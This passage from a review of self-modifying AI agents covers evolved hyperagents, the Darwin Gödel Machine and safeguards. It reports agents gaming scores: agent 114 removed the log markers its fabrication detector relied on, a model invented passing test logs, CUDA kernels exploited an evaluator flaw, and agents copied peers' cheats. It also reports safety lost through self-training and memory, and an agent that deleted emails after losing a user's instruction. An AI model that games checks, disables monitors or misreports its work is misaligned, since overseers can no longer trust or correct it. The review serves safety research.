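Zhang and colleagues then evolved hyperagents for two other tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. For the final test, the agent had to write a new function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

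| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise in the paper review score from 0 to 0.71 overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model could not judge papers. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half the papers in that set had been accepted and guessing would score about 0.5. The gain in judgement is therefore closer to a rise from 0.5 to 0.71. Some of the conference decisions may also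 have been in the language model's training data.

The two ablations, each of which removes one part of the method, have the same problem. A median of zero probably means that most runs never fixed the format, so it is weak evidence of how well they could have learned to judge papers. The version without an archive also loses all selection by score, as did the corresponding version of the DGM. The reward design results are better evidence because the versions had different scores above zero, and the full method did significantly better than both ablations.

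The hand-customised DGM is the most informative comparison. Its diagnosis instructions suited the new tasks, but agents could not change them. The hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant on either task. With five pairs of runs, the test Zhang and colleagues used can reach significance only if all five pairs favour the same method, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage. The results suggest that evolving the improvement procedure can replace adapting it by hand, but not that it works better.

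The hyperagents' reward functions almost always produced robots that jumped, while those from the hand-customised DGM often produced robots that only stood tall. Standing tall is a local optimum for body height, and a robot has to leave it to learn to jump.

The meta agents also built themselves records of which changes had raised scores and a memory for notes to later generations. In one run, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. A later edit overcorrected, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. The meta agent recorded both results and rewrote the instructions to include explicit reasons for rejecting a paper. Other meta agents planned large changes when many rounds remained and small repairs near the end.

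### Testing the improver separately

A higher task score does not reveal whether the meta agent has improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called imp@k, for improvement in k attempts:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent can create up to k new task agents but cannot change itself. The best new agent is chosen using separate validation tasks. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.45, imp@50 is the difference, 0.25.

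Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and reward design and measured imp@50 on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the hyperagents had never seen. To find out which part mattered, they transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately.

| Evolved part used | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
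| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The evolved meta agent alone accounted for nearly all the gain, which is good evidence that the meta agents had become better at making improvements. Agents from the hand-customised DGM gained nothing on the new task. However, the starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the meta agents' advantage may come from a general habit of checking why answers fail, which would help with any task that starts with such a failure. The human-designed grader, ProofAutoGrader, scored 0.670.

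The head start also faded in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began with the simple initial agent reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. A transferred meta agent also raised ProofAutoGrader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Letting agents choose the parents

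In a smaller trial, hyperagents could also edit the rule for picking parents. The search began with random choice, and the newest agent in the archive then chose the next parents using its own version of the rule. Every run soon came up with a form of upper confidence bound selection, a standard method that adds a bonus for options the search has rarely tried:

selection score = performance + c√(ln(total children + 1)/(agent's children + 1))

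When there are 30 children in total, an agent with none gets a bonus of 1.85c and an agent with nine gets 0.59c. Later versions added bonuses for variety and recency, and some explored more when progress stalled.

The average score on paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. None of these differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues think the evolved rules may have become too complicated and sensitive. They are also harder to evaluate than an ordinary edit, because the effect of a selection rule becomes clear only over many generations.

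### Better agents, better improvers and acceleration

"Self-improvement" can mean that a search produces better agents, that it produces better improvers, or that improvement speeds up. There is strong evidence that searches produce better agents. Evolved agents did better on tasks that the search had not used, and many of the gains carried over to other language models. For example, when Liu and colleagues ran their agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting agent solved 45.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the agent that MGM had evolved with a different model solved 75.0%.

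Selection can raise scores even if each edit is no more likely to help than before, so higher scores alone don't show that an improver has become better. HGM's clade scores have a similar limitation, because an agent's descendants may succeed by inheriting useful code rather than by being better at editing. The imp@50 experiment is more convincing because it starts different meta agents from the same task agent and compares what they produce. So far, this evidence covers one new task and five transferred agents.

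For self-improvement to accelerate, each improver would have to build a better one, so that equal amounts of computing brought growing gains, such as 5, 10 and then 20 points. No experiment described here has found this. The hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments were also poorly suited to detecting it. They measured progress by round instead of by computing used, although evolved agents can make more model calls in each round. They also used a fixed test, which leaves less room for gains as scores approach the maximum.

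### What self-editing cannot add

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes a limit on self-improvement that applies however good the improver becomes. It covers programs that answer yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, with unlimited time and memory. Let C(A) be the set of all problems that such programs can solve with access to a resource A, such as a database. If an agent with access to A rewrites itself by a computable procedure, any program it produces that always gives an answer still solves a problem in C(A), even if the agent rewrites its own improver.

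Self-editing cannot enable an agent to solve uncomputable problems, because the original agent and its rewriting procedure together form one program, and anything that program produces was computable from the start. For example, no ordinary program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so no sequence of self-edits can produce one that does. Access to another resource can enlarge the set of solvable problems, but that ability comes from the resource, not the self-editing.

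This does not limit practical improvement, as Lu makes clear. C(A) includes problems that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, so an agent can become enormously faster and more reliable while staying within C(A). It can also learn rules it did not know before.

Lu's other results concern when an agent can be sure it has learned a rule correctly. Suppose a hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if the total is odd. The agent tests the numbers 3, 5 and 6.

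| Number | Binary | Rule 1: last two digits | Rule 2: third digit from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

Both rules pass all three tests but disagree on the number 1. If the agent had tested 1 instead of 6, three answers would have been enough to identify the rule, because the agent knows the rule's form. Without such knowledge, there is no general way to choose the tests. Lu proves that no program can take the code of any two programs that always answer yes or no and reliably produce a finite set of tests that includes an input on which they differ, if one exists.

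## Gaming the score and losing safe behaviour, 1996 to 2026

Two programs can pass all the same tests and still behave differently, but an evolutionary search usually selects programs by score alone. It copies whatever raises the score, whether or not the designer wanted it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 uses a trick that scores 2 points without doing the task, every other candidate scores 1, and candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores. The ratio of candidates that use the trick to those that don't then doubles each generation. After 10 generations just over half the population uses the trick, and after 15 about 97% does.

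An evolutionary search needs to find a trick only once, and a trick that games the score is often easier to find by chance than a real solution. Researchers therefore had to change the pole-balancing score to penalise wiggling.

The same process also produces solutions that people welcome. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks in 1996 to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A bug disabled the arm's main motor, which made the search take five times as long as before. The networks still reached the target by turning the elbow slowly one way and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round.

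### Cases from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 most striking stories of this kind from 90 submissions by the researchers involved. Because of that selection, the collection shows how many ways a score can go wrong but not how often it happens.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of learning to walk, because falling was fast enough to score well. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. Krcah first scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them on how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.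 This made their scores nearly ten times higher without any jumping.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, researchers scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

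Charles Ofria's case is the most worrying for safety testing. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system tested the mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

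Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. This helped, but some organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then outbreed its rivals. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

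### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In the SWE-bench experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes responded to very long inputs by writing out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests of a Django feature had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none of them. The false log became part of the agent's context, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed the tests.

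Sakana AI describes this as the system hacking its reward function. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination, which fits better because the score came from the benchmark's own tests and a false log could not raise it.

They then ran the DGM for 150 iterations with the new goal of reducing this fabrication. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for a log without such imitations. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools in all its calls to Claude, but only if the log had no imitations. The final score, at most 2, was the average over the three tasks.

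One agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67 without gaming the metric. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, so that false calls were easier to spot. Later edits tried remedies such as deleting a reported tool result when the tool had not run.

Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. The second edit replaced the markers with a different log format, against instructions not to change them. The detector then found no markers, so it reported no fabrication, but the underlying problem remained. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure.

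A comment in the edited code mentions only the use of a structured format instead of text markers, as an ordinary programmer's comment might. The edit alone does not show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector. Whatever the intent, a search that returns its highest-scoring agent would have returned agent 114 and passed over the honest one. The researchers noticed because the DGM records every change.

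Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detector's code from the agents while the agents edited themselves. They report that objective hacking happened more often when the code was visible, but give no figures. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, and an agent could remove those markers without seeing the detector's code.

### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

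Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025 with the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed the flaw.

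The company's researchers later checked 200 of the benchmark's 250 tasks and judged more than 80 to be compromised (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Without those tasks, the average speedup of their own system fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

One kernel ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version at multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix. Every entry off the diagonal is zero, so the kernel only had to multiply each row of the other matrix by one number. The PyTorch version did not use this shortcut. The kernel did the task properly, but the task compared it with an inefficient PyTorch version, which accounted for most of the speedup.

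The other kernel was 124 times as fast. Its task included a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task had only one entry, so the share was always 1, whatever the earlier calculations produced. The kernel skipped those calculations and wrote in the 1, which passes the test but would not work on longer lists.

With a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel in several settings, Lange and colleagues still found speedups of up to 2.5 times. Some of those kernels slowed down on input sizes that the search had not used. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) uses Sakana AI's original archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison, but first reviews the fastest kernel for each problem and moves on to the next fastest if that kernel games the test.

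*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures how common the problem is. Agents built on three leading models repeatedly improved code using a public set of tests, and the researchers then checked the code on tasks the agents had not seen. The public score rose without any gain on the unseen tasks in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of a set of algorithm problems. The score also became less reliable the longer the agents worked to raise it, with the share of such cases growing from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

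### Improvement that weakens safety

An agent can also become less safe as a side effect of getting better at its task. Its score is accurate, so it has not cheated, but the score leaves out something people wanted to keep. Shao, Ren and colleagues call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights and the agent's memory, tools and workflow (how it orders and combines calls to the model).

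For the first part, the researchers tested models before and after self-training. In one method, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model they tested with this method became less safe, even when its training data contained nothing openly harmful. They repeated the training for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten, and found that it declined gradually. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

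Memory and workflow can have a similar effect even when the model stays frozen. In both experiments below, agents first improved at ordinary coding and then received requests for harmful code.

| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful request succeeded before | Harmful request succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
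| Workflow: 20 rounds of automatic redesign | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The redesigned workflow asks the model for three separate answers and then combines them, which looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer. In one case it favoured a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

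A rough calculation suggests that picking one of three answers could explain most of the drop in refusals. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the chance that all three are refusals is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The best DGM agent also makes up to three attempts and picks one, so it may refuse less often than the original agent. Its SWE-bench score would not show this.

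Memory can also lead to gaming. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had given a customer an unjustified refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. With these in memory, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that harmed the user or the business in many cases. None did so without them. One medical agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers deliberately put a misleading pattern in these histories, so the results don't measure how often such patterns would arise in practice.

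The results for tools are weaker evidence of decline. In 25 tests, agents had the chance to write a tool for a harmless task, then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the 371 samples. Neither experiment compares an agent before and after it evolved, so they don't show that collecting tools makes agents' judgement worse. They do show that agents are bad at judging the safety of code, which becomes more dangerous when agents collect tools.

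None of these experiments used the DGM or its successors. The closest is the workflow search, which, like the DGM, rewrites code around a frozen model and keeps the versions that score well.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some newer searches, such as Group-Evolving Agents, let agents read one another's code changes and logs. If one agent finds a way to game the score, others could learn it from these records as well as by inheriting it.

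*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how easily cheating spreads between agents that see each other's work. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

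Only 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Teammates' cheating had a larger effect. Vaid gave agents a record of earlier submissions and varied how many of those submissions were cheats labelled as accepted.

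| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

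A rejected cheat could still lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that the cheat itself shows agents a working method, which they can copy even if the label says "rejected".

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and did not label any work as accepted. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

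In an evolving group, a high score in an archive is much like an accepted label, and agent 114's perfect score would have made its edit look like the one to copy. An archive that keeps failures as possible stepping stones also keeps failed cheats where other agents can read them. Even honest failures may lead agents to cheat. On one problem, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

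But Vaid's agents did not evolve, since their code and weights stayed fixed and they were not selected by score. Their tasks also could not be passed honestly, whereas SWE-bench tasks are solvable and agents cannot see the tests while they work. Cheating also carried over poorly from one agent to another. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Agents in an evolving group are more like the fresh agent, except that they can also inherit or copy code, which may preserve a cheat better than notes do. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a shared memory causes lasting harm.

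### What remains a prediction

Researchers have observed self-modifying agents gaming a score, and other kinds of agents losing safe behaviour as they improved. Zhang and colleagues also warn that misalignment could grow from one generation to the next if a benchmark leaves out safety, and that an agent's code could become too complicated for people to understand or control. In their own runs they found no harmful or malicious behaviour, and people could still follow the edits.

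The gradual loss of safety during self-training is some evidence for the first prediction, but self-training changed the model's weights, which the DGM leaves fixed. Researchers could test the prediction for agents with a frozen model by measuring refusals in every ancestor of an evolved agent.

An agent could also fail by behaving safely only when someone is testing it. Ofria's organisms evolved similar behaviour because selection removed those that revealed their true copying speed. The same could happen to self-modifying agents if a search discards those that fail a safety test and the test is easy to recognise. Agent 114 disabled the measurement, which was simpler because it did not require telling a test from ordinary use.

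## Safeguards and the dispute over control, 2019 to 2026

Charles Ofria could fix the test for digital organisms only after seeing how they had evaded it. A designer has to foresee such a failure to prevent it, but people use open-ended search because it finds things nobody foresaw. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between control and creativity.

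Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between freedom and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The free society will probably discover more, including things it would be better not to publish, such as new weapons. The controlled society may never develop the technology. The researchers say it is unclear how to get the most benefit with the least risk, and they offer few confident recommendations.

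### Steering a search indirectly

Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can score candidates on accuracy, which is almost the same as the goal. In open-ended search, the designer instead rewards something that might eventually lead to the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or awards research grants.

They use biological evolution as an example, imagining that someone started it to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with that goal. The people it produced developed desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that used to promote reproduction but no longer reliably do. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. A designer could therefore lose control because the search rewards something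 other than the goal, or because the resulting agents want something other than what the search rewards.

Safety researchers usually try to close such gaps. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including justice, love and intellectual life, exists because humans stopped pursuing reproduction above all else. An agent that outgrows its original incentives might likewise adopt better or worse ones. Ecoffet and colleagues think the chances depend partly on whether there are objective moral truths that a reasoning agent would discover, which philosophers dispute.

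Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused great ecological damage, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The fox breeders chose the parents in each generation and kept the animals in captivity, whereas the toads and bees spread through ecosystems that nobody controlled. Self-modifying agents in a laboratory are closer to the foxes, but they would be closer to the toads if they interacted with the public and with one another.

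Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable a search is by stopping it partway, making several copies and continuing each with different random choices. If the copies end up with similar results, a designer can forecast at least the general outcome. The hyperagents showed some of this regularity. When they could edit the rule for picking parents, every run arrived at a version of the same standard method. However, all the runs used language models that had probably been trained on text about that method, so the similarity may be due more to the models than to evolutionary search.

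### Whether to go ahead

Clune's 2019 essay on AI-generating algorithms discusses their dangers, and its strongest argument is that people might get little warning. A search could produce nothing remarkable for years and then advance rapidly once someone combines the right components, even without more computing power. The first scientist to succeed might realise it only afterwards. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. Self-modifying agents have not made this kind of sudden advance.

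Clune also worried about the values such a search would produce. If agents have to compete to survive in a simulated world, deception and violence may help them, and a designer could reward these traits without noticing. If harsh competition were also the fastest route to general AI, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk. He was also concerned that people would find the resulting system harder to understand than one they had built piece by piece. The agents of 2025 and 2026 partly ease this concern because the part that evolves is ordinary code that people can read, although the language model inside remains opaque.

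Clune nevertheless urged more researchers to take up the approach, partly because he thought society would probably pursue the fastest path to AI anyway and would be better off knowing the risks. That is a good reason to prepare but a weaker reason to recruit more researchers, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

Hughes and colleagues argue that safety is part of what makes an open-ended system useful. By their definition, people must be able to learn from what the system produces. If its inventions become too complex for anyone to understand, nobody can supervise it properly, and it stops being open-ended for human observers. A developer who wants useful discoveries therefore has a reason to keep the system understandable. This is their strongest argument, but a system that no longer meets the definition can keep running, and its owner may be happy with results that work even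 if nobody knows why.

They also point out that people cannot steer such a system just by adjusting its objective, because it may not have a well-defined one. A system exploring all of mathematics could end up pursuing obscure theorems, so they want it to alert people to unexpected results that might matter. For dangers that nobody can predict, they propose safety measures that grow stronger with each new failure. This works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

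Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a safety check on a changing system goes out of date. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

where h(A) is the harm it would cause and Mₜ is what the observer has learned by time t. A check fails if one future artifact has an estimated risk below the acceptable limit while a later one has a risk above it. Suppose the limit is 1 and an observer has seen 20 versions of an agent. If the estimated risk is 0.5 for version 21 and 3 for version 60, approving version 21 is no reason to trust version 60.

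In this example the observer can already predict the danger. The formula does not cover the more worrying case, in which the estimate for version 60 is also 0.5 but the true risk is 3. Open-endedness makes such mistakes more likely, because an open-ended system will always go on to produce artifacts that are harder to predict. Those artifacts are not necessarily more harmful, however, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from their definition of open-endedness alone.

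One argument in the dispute is that safety, speed and novelty form a three-way trade-off, in which improving any two must make the third worse. Its proponents cite OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. The agent's public library of add-on skills grew to over 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This example shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it must. A better testing method could make a search both faster and safer.

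The practical disagreement is about timing. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed first, but they are not entirely consistent about what should wait. They first ask for this "before further development", then later say that they do not want to constrain development broadly and that their concern is deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. If their concern is deployment, both groups could support experiments in a closed laboratory, but they would still have to settle what those experiments must show before anyone releases the agents.

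### The safeguards in use

The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and with hyperagents used similar safeguards. All the agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop faulty or harmful code from damaging the host computer or reaching other systems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe these as software containers with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks.

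The experiments provide little evidence of how well the sandboxes would contain an agent that tried to escape, because Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the DGM's agents. Agents also need some resources from outside their sandbox. The hyperagents could install common software packages from a local copy, and they relied on language models run by outside companies. More useful agents will need more access, as an email assistant must be able to use email. A sandbox also does not protect people who later run an evolved agent outside it. The DGM's designers did not use their evolved agents in real software development, and they discourage others from running them without a sandbox.

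Limits on time, memory and computing power stop a faulty agent from running forever or using up the machine's resources. Both projects completed their planned rounds under such limits, which shows that the limits allow useful work. It doesn't show that they ever stopped anything dangerous. The time limit matters particularly for hyperagents, because an agent could run a whole evolutionary search within a single round. But each limit applies to one run of an agent, while its code changes remain in the archive, so a harmful tendency could build up over many short runs. Designers will also want to raise the limits as agents take on longer tasks.

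Of the safeguards, the record of every change has the best evidence behind it. It lets people trace a behaviour to the edit that caused it and go back to an earlier version. Researchers used it to discover that agent 114 had removed the markers their detector relied on. Rong He, who had not built the DGM, later used its public logs to test whether its diagnosis step worked. The hyperagents' logs also include prompts, tool calls and failed attempts.

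Sheth and colleagues expect open-ended systems to be hard to trace, because a small early change can have large effects later. The DGM is an easy case, since each agent has one parent and only six edits separate the best SWE-bench agent from the original. Tracing gets harder when agents copy ideas from one another's logs, as in Group-Evolving Agents. The reliability of the record also depends on the program that keeps it. Agent 114 could change what its own code wrote in the log, but the archive, which it could not change, kept a copy of the edit.

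A record of changes helps only if someone reads it. According to a report cited by Sheth and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The DGM produced about six agents a day, so one person spending 15 minutes on each edit could review them all in an hour and a half. At the same rate, reviewing 6,000 a day would take nearly 190 people working eight-hour days.

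Human review is meant to catch changes that score well but that people would reject. People monitored the DGM's search but did not have to approve each change, so agent 114 could receive a perfect score before anyone had judged its edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may eventually evolve faster than people can audit them, and that the present safeguards could become infeasible. Sheth and colleagues suggest using low-compute automatic monitors to check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. They also suggest limiting how much a system may change between versions, which would slow the search to a pace reviewers could match.

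The remaining safeguard is an evaluator that the agents cannot edit, which stops them from rewriting their scores. It worked in the DGM's main experiments, where invented test results could not raise an agent's score. In the hyperagent experiments, the agents also had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents the answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the search. Even an evaluator that agents cannot edit can fail if it relies on information that the agent supplies, as happened with agent 114.

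### Does a frozen model limit the danger?

A frozen model does limit the search, because it cannot learn new skills through training while the search runs, and whatever caution its developer trained into it stays in the weights. The DGM's designers say their work stayed within safe boundaries partly because the models available at the time were limited.

But an agent's behaviour also depends on how its scaffold constructs the model's input and uses its output. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the DGM's score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. In the misevolution experiments, a frozen model refused far fewer harmful requests after its agent had stored memories of ordinary coding work.

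Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw incident in which an ordinary feature had this effect. A user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier conversation and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent had evolved a similar way of summarising long conversations. Such summaries are useful for long programming tasks, but SWE-bench does not measure whether they preserve a user's safety instructions.

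An evolved scaffold can also keep working after the model it evolved with is replaced. The DGM's best agent scored higher when Zhang and colleagues moved it to a newer model, without any further search. Freezing the model therefore limits what an agent can do during one experiment, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stay as cautious as the original or equally capable afterwards.

### Adding safety to the score

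If selection preserves only what the score measures, an obvious remedy is to measure safety too. The DGM paper suggests that a search could then improve an agent's safeguards in the same way it improves the agent's programming. The DGM experiment on reducing invented tool calls gives this some support, although the agent that made real progress scored lower than agent 114.

A search that adds each agent's task success rate to its refusal rate can rank a less safe agent higher. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and refuses 95% of harmful requests, while agent B solves 60% and refuses 90%. A scores 145 and B scores 150, so the search ranks B higher, although B complies with twice as many harmful requests. A minimum standard avoids this. If every agent must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, B should fail however many tasks it solves.

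When a search tests many agents, some may still meet a minimum standard by luck. An agent that refuses 90% of harmful requests in the long run has about a 6% chance of refusing at least 95 out of 100 in a test. Agents could also pass by recognising the test, as Ofria's organisms did. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues recommend varied, regularly updated tests and separate tests that the search does not use. A separate test is fairer because the search has not selected agents for passing it, but it gradually loses this advantage if designers keep adjusting the search until its winners pass.

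A safety score also depends on observed behaviour, so someone has to run an unsafe candidate before the score can penalise it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a small version of this problem as a benchmark, in which novelty search must find as many robot behaviours as possible without testing one that hits a wall. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviours already known to be safe. That would reduce the risk but rule out many of the surprising results that make open-ended search worthwhile. Safety should be part of the score, but a search still needs a sandbox for candidates that turn out to be unsafe and an independent test for those that appear safe.

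### Plans to remove the limits

By 2026, developers were openly planning to give such systems more control over their own development. Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, has set up a Tokyo laboratory to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building AI. The company eventually plans to build agents that write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying models, which would then no longer be frozen.

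The company says it has seen evolutionary searches drift away from familiar conditions, self-modifications pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents find ways around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and promises to publish its work openly. It also wants to reduce the computing power that self-improvement requires, so that countries and institutions with modest computing resources can use it. If it succeeds, many more groups could run these searches, and safety would depend less on the precautions of a few laboratories.

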